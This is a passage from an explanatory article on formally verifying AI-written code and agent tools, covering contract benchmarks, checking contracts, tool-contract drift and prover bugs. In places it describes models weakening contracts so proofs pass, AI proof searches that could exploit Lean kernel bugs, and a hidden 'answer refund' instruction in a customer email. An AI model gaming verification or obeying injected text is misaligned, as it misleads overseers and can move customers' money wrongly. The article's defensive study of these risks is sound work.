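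The second benchmark consists of VeriContest's LeetCode problems, which allowed a direct check of the contracts. Of the 1,316 solutions that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed checks that the precondition matched the reference and that the postcondition accepted right results and rejected wrong ones. In many of the others, the contract would also have accepted wrong code, and the code was apparently right because the model programs well.

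### How well models turn plain language into conditions

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well models write contracts from plain descriptions, using 581 problems from Codeforces, where contestants can try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs called hacks. A correct precondition must reject any hack that the site rejects as invalid input. When a hack succeeds, the broken program produces a realistic wrong result that a correct postcondition must reject.

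Each model could use Verus and a few correct examples, and had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. A contract counted as correct only if it passed every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts did not compile.

Without the bad examples, GPT-5.3 Codex would have appeared to succeed on 76.6% of the problems. On almost 19% of the problems, its contract accepted everything it should have but also something it should have rejected. Even when its contract was wrong, the model often understood the problem well enough to solve it. Agarwal and colleagues had its Python solutions for 187 such problems, and 153 were correct.

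Code from real projects is harder to describe than contest problems. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. It also contains mutants, which are versions of each function altered by, for example, changing a condition or a return value. Only mutants that failed the project's tests were kept. The benchmark applies two checks to a generated set of postconditions. The set passes the first if the original function never violates it, so it is not visibly too strong. It passes the second if, in addition, every mutant violates it, so it is not visibly too weak.

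GPT-5 passed the first test in 48% of its attempts and both tests in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the first in 63% and both in 21%. The figures for these 2025 models average over attempts in which they received the code, its documentation or both. Unfamiliar notation caused part of the difficulty. A short guide to the contract language raised Claude's rates to 81% and 28% when it received both code and documentation, but the gap between the two tests remained.

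Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that postconditions had failed to catch. In 78% of cases, the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely, often checking only its type or a rough range. In another 16%, they left part of an object's state unconstrained, much like a contract without a frame condition. Both errors matter for agents' tools. For example, a postcondition that only requires refund to return "done" or "failed" constrains the returned value too loosely.

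The strength of a contract also depends on what the model is asked to write. Richter and Wehrheim gave three models the descriptions of the HumanEval problems and asked for only postconditions in one case and full contracts in the other. The tool CrossHair then searched for inputs on which a correct program would violate the contract. When the models wrote only postconditions, 76% to 82% of the specifications admitted invalid inputs. With full contracts, 10% to 12% did.

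In one problem, the function must find the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime. A postcondition from the first setting requires only that the result be a prime factor, not the largest one. No condition excludes the input 1, and CrossHair reported a bug in a correct program for that input.

Training can make models much better at writing contracts. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to write contracts in Lean, rewarding them when the contracts gave the right verdicts on test cases and satisfied a language-model judge. On 300 test problems, a 27-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate rose from 4.5% to 65.7%, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5. Two experts reviewed 100 contracts that had passed the automatic checks, half of them from a smaller model trained in the same way, and found 90 correct.

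### Whether preconditions are the weaker side

All ten errors in that review were in preconditions. The models had left out limits such as the permitted range of a number or the requirement that the answer fit into 32 bits. Together with the high rate of invalid inputs that Richter and Wehrheim found, this suggests that models are worse at preconditions than at postconditions. The other evidence points the other way:

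| Evidence | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and Wehrheim, full contracts | 10–12% admit invalid inputs | 16–29% fail on a correct program |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fails 9% of tests with invalid inputs and 7% with valid ones | Fails 11% of tests with wrong results and 11% with right ones |
| Wang and colleagues, 100 contracts that passed automatic checks | 10 errors | No errors |
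| Wang and colleagues, 300 reference problems | 3 errors | 10 errors |

The models that produced the 76% to 82% in the first study had not been asked for preconditions. The ten errors in the expert review were also probably missed because the language-model judge examined the postcondition closely but not the precondition, which was tested on only a few inputs. Developers tend to neglect preconditions and tests tend to cover them poorly, but they do not seem harder to write than postconditions.

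This neglect is more dangerous for an agent's tools than for contest problems. If the precondition of a contest function omits an upper limit on its input, a proof only has to cover more cases than necessary. If the precondition of `refund` omits the upper limit, the agent can pay out too much. A contest description also lists the permitted inputs, whereas a refund policy may leave out conditions that every employee takes for granted, such as that the order must belong to the customer requesting the refund.

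Preconditions also matter for finding bugs in existing code. Richter and Wehrheim tried their contracts on 31 real bugs in small Python programs, of which CrossHair can find 19 with expert-written contracts. It found 14 with the models' full contracts and between 3 and 5 with postconditions alone. With postconditions alone, most of its warnings were false alarms. For example, it reported an error at −1 hours for a function that calculates the angles of a clock's hands.

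### Testing a contract on good and bad examples

A developer can test a contract before anyone has written the function. Take order 17 again, with 120 dollars paid, 30 refunded and a request for another 60. The table compares the short contract for refund, which mentions only the refunded sum, with the full one, which adds the payment and the frame condition:

| State after the call | Correct verdict | Short contract | Full contract |
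|---|---|---|---|
| 90 refunded, 60 sent | accept | accepts | accepts |
| 60 refunded, 60 sent | reject | rejects | rejects |
| 90 refunded, nothing sent | reject | accepts | rejects |
| 90 refunded, 60 sent, sum paid changed to 180 | reject | accepts | rejects |

The last two rows show that the short contract is too weak. The precondition needs examples too. On this order, it should accept amounts of 1 and 90 dollars and reject 0, −5 and 91.

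Lahiri describes an automated version in which software checks that a postcondition accepts known correct results, then replaces each with a wrong one and counts how many of those the postcondition rejects. In one case, the function had to return the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had rated its postcondition as strong. It required every returned element to be in both lists and no element to appear twice, but a function that always returns an empty list meets those requirements. The automated test found this gap, which can be fixed by also requiring the result to include every common element.

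Many conditions cannot be run directly as code. For example, a computer can test a condition for every x in a list, but it cannot try every whole number. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to compile more kinds of conditions into ordinary code. Wang and colleagues pair each postcondition with a second version that a computer can run, then prove that the two agree on all valid inputs.

If a correct program already exists, a contract can also be tested against mutants, and it is too weak if it still accepts a faulty one. Zhang and Zhai found that their results hardly depended on the choice of mutants. In Python, removing any one of the 11 kinds of automatic change altered the average success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. But mutants can only show whether a contract closely describes the program, so if the program is wrong, a contract that describes the error precisely can pass every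 mutant test.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use wrong results to train models. Their models receive a Dafny program without its annotations and have to write the contract and invariants. During training, they earn up to half of the reward for an answer that Dafny can read, compile and verify. The other half depends on the share of wrong results that the contract rejects. In one example, a function returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty:

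| Input | Wrong result | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Contract A has the precondition that the list is not empty and the postcondition that the result is no smaller than any entry. Contract B has no precondition, and its postcondition adds that the result must be in the list if the list is not empty. Both can pass verification, but A earns a quarter of the second half of the reward and B earns three quarters. An input that violates the precondition counts as accepted, so a model cannot raise its score by excluding difficult inputs. Contracts with the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false" earn nothing, even if they verify.

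On a benchmark that the models had not trained on, this method raised the average share of wrong results rejected by a 7-billion-parameter model from 18% to 24%. The share of its answers that Dafny verified almost doubled, but only to 10%. Huang and colleagues also tested each part of the reward separately on a smaller model. Its contracts became weaker when they removed the reward for rejecting wrong results. When they trained it only on that reward, the model rejected more wrong results than with both rewards, but Dafny could verify fewer of its answers than before the training.

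### Comparing two versions and asking people

Another way to find errors is to formalize the same requirement twice and compare the versions. Wang and colleagues attempted proofs for their pairs of postconditions and found errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the language-model judges. One postcondition looked right to a human reviewer, but Lean grouped its symbols differently than its author intended, so the condition rejected every possible result.

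However, the two versions can agree and both be wrong. Of the 300 problems that a person reviewed, 14 had errors in their contracts. Nine of these had passed the proof of agreement because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. The system had derived the second version from the first, so the two were not independent. A company could have two models formalize its refund policy separately. This should expose more differences, but both models might still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

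Asking a model to judge the contract takes less work than testing it but is unreliable. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

Human review catches different errors. The reviewer of the 300 problems compared each part of a contract with the problem description and had to support every objection with a concrete example. This review found 12 of the 14 contract errors, while the proofs found 5. When a contract is based on a company's policy, reviewers who know the policy should check that every sentence of it has a condition and that every condition has a reason in the policy. The second check matters because models also add unsupported requirements. Among 50 faulty sets of postconditions that Zhang and Zhai examined, 34% failed because they required something that neither the code nor its documentation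 supported.

Most people who know a refund policy cannot read logical formulas, but they can judge examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the system discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but people could check a contract by answering the same kind of question.

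### Keeping the contract out of reach

A contract that has passed review still has to be frozen, as in the pipelines described earlier, so that a model cannot weaken it to make a proof succeed. Wang and colleagues do this within a single automated pipeline, where one stage writes the precondition and postcondition, and later stages cannot change them once they have passed their checks. While the contract can still be repaired, they instruct the model to return it unchanged if the only repair that compiles would weaken its meaning. They name one subtle form of weakening, restricting "for every" to a range that the problem does not mention. For example, a contract for refund might protect only the first 1,000 other orders, which would make it easy to test and almost identical in appearance to the correct one.

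Freezing a contract also preserves any mistakes in it. If a correct function cannot meet its contract because the postcondition is too strong, someone must be able to reopen the contract. A person who knows the requirement should make that decision, and the revised contract should be checked against the same examples and reviewed in the same way as the original.

### Whether formalizing intent is now the main difficulty

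Lahiri argues that the success of AI programming will depend mainly on "intent formalization", the translation of what a user wants into conditions that a machine can check. AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks plausible. Proof tools can help only if there is a specification to check the code against, and there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In his view, a few tests may be enough to clarify an ambiguous request, while full contracts suit software in which errors have serious consequences.

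The results for small programs largely support him. AI systems have proved every solution in VeriContest, but GPT-5.5 wrote correct contracts for only 57% of the problems. In the work of Vempaty and colleagues, fewer than half of the solutions with a proof and working code also had a contract that passed the checks. Proofs for existing libraries and large systems still take major effort, so formalizing intent is not the only difficulty there.

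However, models are quickly getting better at translating descriptions into contracts. When given test cases in its instructions, the model that Wang and colleagues trained wrote contracts that passed the tests for 92% of the problems in Verina, a separate benchmark. If progress continues, models may soon translate a clear description into a contract about as reliably as they now translate it into code.

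An unclear description is a different problem because it leaves a decision open. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurred twice. A better model can notice the ambiguity, but only the user can resolve it. Benchmarks with fixed correct answers don't measure how well such ambiguities get resolved.

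The effort is manageable for an agent's tools, because a shop might need a few dozen conditions, and once people have checked them, they apply to every refund. Conditions for an individual request are harder to handle, because nobody has reviewed them in advance. In the earlier example, the agent was supposed to transfer money to Alice if the balance exceeded 1,000 dollars, but the model's precondition required only that the agent had looked up the balance. A question in the style of TiCoder could have exposed the error before any money moved: "If the balance is 600 dollars, should the transfer go ahead?"

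## Assumptions a proof rests on

A proof that refund_lines stays within the refund limit rests on assumptions. One is that the conditions express what the shop wants. Even if they do, the running system can exceed the limit if a tool breaks its contract, a compiler mistranslates the code or the prover accepts a bad proof. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof's conclusion to be true of the running system.

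### Tools that break their contracts

A verifier that checks a plan has no information about a tool except the tool's contract. Suppose the plan is to refund 60 dollars on order 17 and then exchange another item on the same order. The verifier proves from the contract of refund that the refunded sum will rise from 30 to 90 dollars, and from the frame condition that the order will still be open for the exchange.

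If the tool's supplier changes the interface so that amounts are in cents, the call refund(17, 60) pays the customer 60 cents instead of 60 dollars. With the opposite change, from cents to dollars, a plan meant to refund 60 dollars would request 6,000 dollars. Even if the interface stays the same, the tool might begin to close each order after a refund, an undocumented side effect. The customer would then get the right amount, but the exchange would fail because the order is closed. In all these cases, every step of the proof is still correct and a prover would accept it again, but the proof no longer applies because it starts from a false contract.

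Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found such changes in released tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. For example, if a request to GitHub's MCP server for a new code repository gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository but version 1.3 creates a public one. If an administrator goes back to version 1.3 while an agent's request is waiting for approval, the request will create a public repository, although it would have created a private one when the agent made it. Comparing the interfaces does not always reveal the difference. One version of DBHub, a database tool, changes data even in read-only mode and a later version refuses, but both give the model the same description.

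Contracts can also be false from the start. MCP tools come with a plain-language description, which is often the nearest thing they have to a contract. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools. It flagged 9.9% of the tools, and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. One tool is described as asking the user for approval before it submits an order to a financial exchange, but its code submits the order at once. A plan that relied on this approval could have a valid proof even though the user was never asked.

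In a hand-checked sample, the method wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions. If that error rate holds for all the tools, the true share of mismatches is closer to 7%, which is still too high for a shop to rely on contracts without checking them. The shop also cannot count on the agent to notice a mismatch. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from tools far less often than explicit error messages.

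The shop can test the contract instead. It can call refund on a test order and compare the order, the list of payments and a sample of other orders before and after. It should repeat the tests for every new version and let its agents use only a version it has tested. During real use, a monitor can check the postcondition after each call and stop the run if the postcondition is false. But tests cover only the calls that somebody tried, and a monitor cannot detect effects on data it does not read, such as a copy of the customer's details sent to an advertising firm.

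Tying calls to one version can also block harmless calls. Kim and Kang tried it on six waiting calls, three of which would have changed meaning under the new version, and it stopped all six. Their own system, which works out from the tool's source code what each call would do, blocked only the three that would have changed. A simpler precaution for the GitHub case is to state every argument, because a request that explicitly specified a private repository had the same effect in both versions.

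Errors can also arise where verified code interacts with other code. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a guide for Dafny users, gives the example of an external table whose contents a ghost variable describes. If the variable is unprotected, a program can assign to it, and Dafny then proves that the table contains an entry that will be missing when the program runs. The same mistake in the shop's contracts would let a plan write its own identity check into the log.

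According to the *Draft Dafny Reference Manual* (2022), the Dafny compiler leaves specifications out of the executable code. If an unverified program passes an agent's request for a 1,000-dollar refund to a verified function, nothing checks the function's precondition unless the developer adds a runtime check.

### A model call inside verified code

Suppose the shop wants software that classifies a customer's email and then acts on it. The order number and amount come from a web form, and a language model supplies only the label:

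    handle(email, order, amount)
      label := ask_model("refund, complaint or other?", email)
      if label = "refund" and identity_verified(order)
         and 0 < amount ≤ order.paid − order.refunded
      then refund(order, amount)
      else if label = "complaint" then open_complaint(order, email)
      else send_to_staff(email)

The most useful postcondition for the call to the model would be that the label is "refund" exactly when the customer is asking for a refund. Nobody can currently prove this, or any similarly useful postcondition, of a language model's free-text answer. There is no formal definition of what counts as asking, and there are too many possible emails. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only try inputs may have to try every one. Models read text as fragments called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens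 there are 10^100 possible emails of just 20 tokens. The bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues compute avoid this problem by covering one prompt at a time.

The code can check the model's answer. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) wraps each model call in a function with its own contract. The function tests the answer against the postcondition. If the answer fails, the function calls the model again and includes the reason for the failure. After a fixed number of failures, it runs a fallback, which is ordinary code that a verifier has already proved to meet the same postcondition. The contract therefore holds whatever the model produces. For the email, the postcondition could be that the label is one of the three allowed words, and the fallback could return "other", which sends the email to staff.

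This guarantees that the label has the required form, but not that it is correct. A model that labelled every email "other" would meet the contract, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a component that always uses its fallback is of little practical use. They also assume that the contracts of all library functions are correct, so the problem of false tool contracts remains.

The alternative is to prove that the code is safe for every answer, as in the proof about the refund monitor. Only one branch of handle calls refund, and the conditions on that branch guarantee an identity check and an amount within the limit. If an email contains the hidden instruction "answer refund", the worst result is a refund within the limit on an order whose owner has passed the identity check. The proof doesn't rule out a refund to somebody who only wanted to complain. If the policy allows refunds only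 to customers who ask for them, the shop needs another check, such as a button the customer has to press.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved something similar for a whole programming language. Every value carries a label for its origin, and the interpreter passes the labels on. Their theorem, checked in Lean, covers every program in the language, including those that have a model write new code and then run it. Roughly, it establishes that changing the secret inputs can't change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. Checking this property requires comparing runs, which a monitor watching a single run can't do.

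Garby and colleagues show why tracking secrets needs a proof. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips that branch, the variable keeps its public mark, although its unchanged value reveals which way the branch went. Garby and colleagues close this gap, but their theorem covers the code around the model and doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are correct.

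### Compiler, runtime and machine

A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, so a proof about the source code does not directly cover those instructions. The compiler can remove a protection without changing the program's results. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives an example from cryptography. Programmers write code whose running time does not depend on the secret key, because otherwise an attacker could learn about the key by measuring that time. A compiler may introduce branches that depend on the key. The program still encrypts correctly, so the proof of its results still holds, but its running time can now reveal information about the key.

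Most languages also need a runtime, support code that does jobs such as reserving memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an error in Lean's runtime. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved that decompressing any compressed file of less than a gigabyte restores the original. Claude ran 105 million tests to try to break the program and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the addition wraps round and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, so the program may then write far more data than it has room for. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error.

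A proof about the compiled program, like those for the 123 libraries, removes much of this layer. If the compiled file includes the runtime, the proof has to cover the runtime's instructions too. A single model of the processor also works for programs written in any language. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for x86, the processor family in most servers. x86 is harder to model than the RISC-V processors in Anthropic's project. For example, one routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in a common RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version the team had to handle.

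The remaining assumption is that the model of the machine and the operating system is accurate. Leip's proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the process. If the model describes an instruction incorrectly, then, as with a false tool contract, the proof is still valid but describes a different machine. Even a perfect model of the shop's server would not include the bank.

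### Gaps in proofs and bugs in provers

A prover can accept a false claim without having any bug, because its user can tell it to. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, as "assume" does in Dafny and Verus. An author can also add an axiom, for example that every refund stays within the limit, or switch off the kernel's checks with a debugging option. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends stronger checks than for honest human work:

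| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in the proof of this theorem |
| List of axioms | Finds added axioms, and gaps in other theorems that the proof uses |
| lean4checker, which runs the stored proof through the kernel again | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| comparator | Finds a changed theorem, and contains harmful code in the proof file |

To use comparator, someone first writes the theorem in a file that the AI system cannot change. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the proof establishes the original theorem and uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. It can also run nanoda, an independent checker written in another language, so that if a bug makes one checker accept an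 invalid proof, the other may still reject it.

Kernel bugs are rare, but two came to light within a week in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use it to prove anything, but comparator was not affected. The other bug was more serious. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it because the bug allowed a proof of "false". Since "false" implies every statement, the same bug could have allowed a "proof" that any faulty refund function meets its contract.

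According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this bug could be exploited even through comparator. The nanoda checker did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the report, and nanoda's bug has also been fixed. Two checkers are still much better than one, but a proof that exploits a bug in each can get past both.

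The code around the kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof exploited an error outside the kernel, in a function that extracts substrings. The error was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

In these cases, people were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and an honest author is unlikely to find one by accident. But an AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes is closer to a deliberate search, which is a good reason to follow Lean's advice.

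### Bugs found in verified systems

The best historical evidence on which layers fail comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

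| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to networks and disks | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not forbid carrying out a request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Programmers usually find the protocols hardest, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs when they reviewed unverified systems. In the verified systems, the proofs had worked for the parts they covered.

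One bug in the connecting code resembles an attack on an agent. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not escape line breaks inside a client's text. A client could therefore send one command containing a line break and have the server carry out two. The verified part received two well-formed commands and handled them correctly.

The faulty specification was IronFleet's. Its code filtered out duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues could disable the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not regard the filter as part of the property they had proved. Without such a filter, a refund service would pay twice if a request were duplicated.

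The study covered a small sample of three systems and 16 bugs. It also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems in compilers or operating systems. But its practical advice suits an agent's tools well. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, and tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The dispute over "formally verified"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people cannot easily check what a claim of verification means. Anyone can reproduce a reported bug, but a claim about all inputs depends on definitions, a model of the program and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate it. Readers used to rely on the researchers' reputation and years of review, and even well-known verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software"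 by a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine. He is optimistic about the technique but wants to abolish the phrase and have people name the properties that have been proved of a program.

Tolmach and Klaus stress that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and in their words "the model is not the code". They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification work and so benefits if customers believe that experts are still needed. In one test they cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses the published Raft protocol. Claude returned more or less the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus suggest using a mechanical translator, ideally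 one proved correct, or running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

Others are more confident. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), in which an AI agent proved all 217 targeted lemmas about Rust's standard libraries, says that "trust is free" because the kernel rejects anything incorrect. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the same argument for invariants proposed by a model. Kleppmann called it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker", though the Lean bugs of July 2026 show that his claim was slightly too strong. But these arguments mostly concern proofs, which Keles agrees people need not review.

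Verification leaves a smaller part of a system to be taken on trust, and people can inspect that part. Bhargavan reports that HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years of use, two bugs turned up in the specifications and users more commonly found bugs in the supporting code, so a reviewer with limited time can focus on those two parts.

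The other reply is that attempted proofs find real bugs, as they did in the compiled libraries and in Anthropic's toolkit for agents. A developer can reproduce each bug in the actual program, so this benefit doesn't depend on a faithful model and meets Keles's own standard.

The remaining question is whether anybody inspects the smaller part that a proof leaves to be trusted. In February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), by a critic in open conflict with the company, then reported three. One was a wrong rounding constant in the specification. An outsider could find it because the specification was public and readable, which supports the case for verification. But the error had remained until a hostile reader looked, which supports Keles's argument. The evidence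 so far justifies a good deal of trust in proofs for exactly what they cover, but little in the label "verified" on its own.

### What an honest statement must list

A statement about a verified property should let a reader find every assumption without reading the proof. For the shop's email handler, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | No call to refund exceeds what is left on the order; the formula is attached |
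| Review of the conditions | Two employees who know the refund policy |
| Code | handle, version 3, Dafny source |
| Inputs covered | Every email, order and amount, and every answer from the model |
| Tool contracts assumed | refund and identity_verified, version 2.1; tested before release, with a monitor in service |
| Other programs | An atomic update in the database prevents two agents from refunding the same money |
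| Compiler and machine | Dafny's compiler, the runtime and the server's operating system, all unverified |
| Prover | Dafny and Z3, with version numbers; no "assume" statements or added axioms |
| Not covered | Whether the model's label is right; whether the bank delivers the money |

Version numbers matter because the statement can become false without any change to the shop's code. Bhargavan's team reruns its proofs whenever the code changes, which keeps the entries for code and prover up to date. But if the supplier releases version 2.2 of refund, the old proof will still pass, and only a new test of the tool can show whether refund still meets its contract.
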